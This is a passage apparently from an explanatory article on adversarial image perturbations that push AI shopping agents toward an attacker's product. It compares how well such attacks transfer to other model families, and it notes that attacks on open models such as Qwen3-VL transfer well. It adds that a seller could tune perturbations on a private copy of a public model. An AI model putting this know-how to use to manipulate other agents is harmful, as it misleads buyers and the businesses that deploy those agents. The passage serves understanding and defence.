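Real attacks could be harder because the attacker may not know which model the agent uses. Han and colleagues succeeded only 4.5% to 23.8% of the time when they tried a perturbation on a different family of models. When Seip and Hein optimized one image for three open models and tried it on GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the agent chose the attacker's product about as often as it did with a clean photo. Yuan and colleagues had more success with closed models, but they only had to change a description of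 a single picture, and they had twice the budget.

An attacker is more likely to succeed against an agent built on an open model. PRAC images made for Qwen3-VL worked almost as well on two modified versions of that model, and about 60% as well on a third. A seller could also test many perturbations on a private copy of the model and upload only the best one. The tests with full access to the model's weights are therefore most relevant to companies that build agents on public models, especially if they change the model only slightly.
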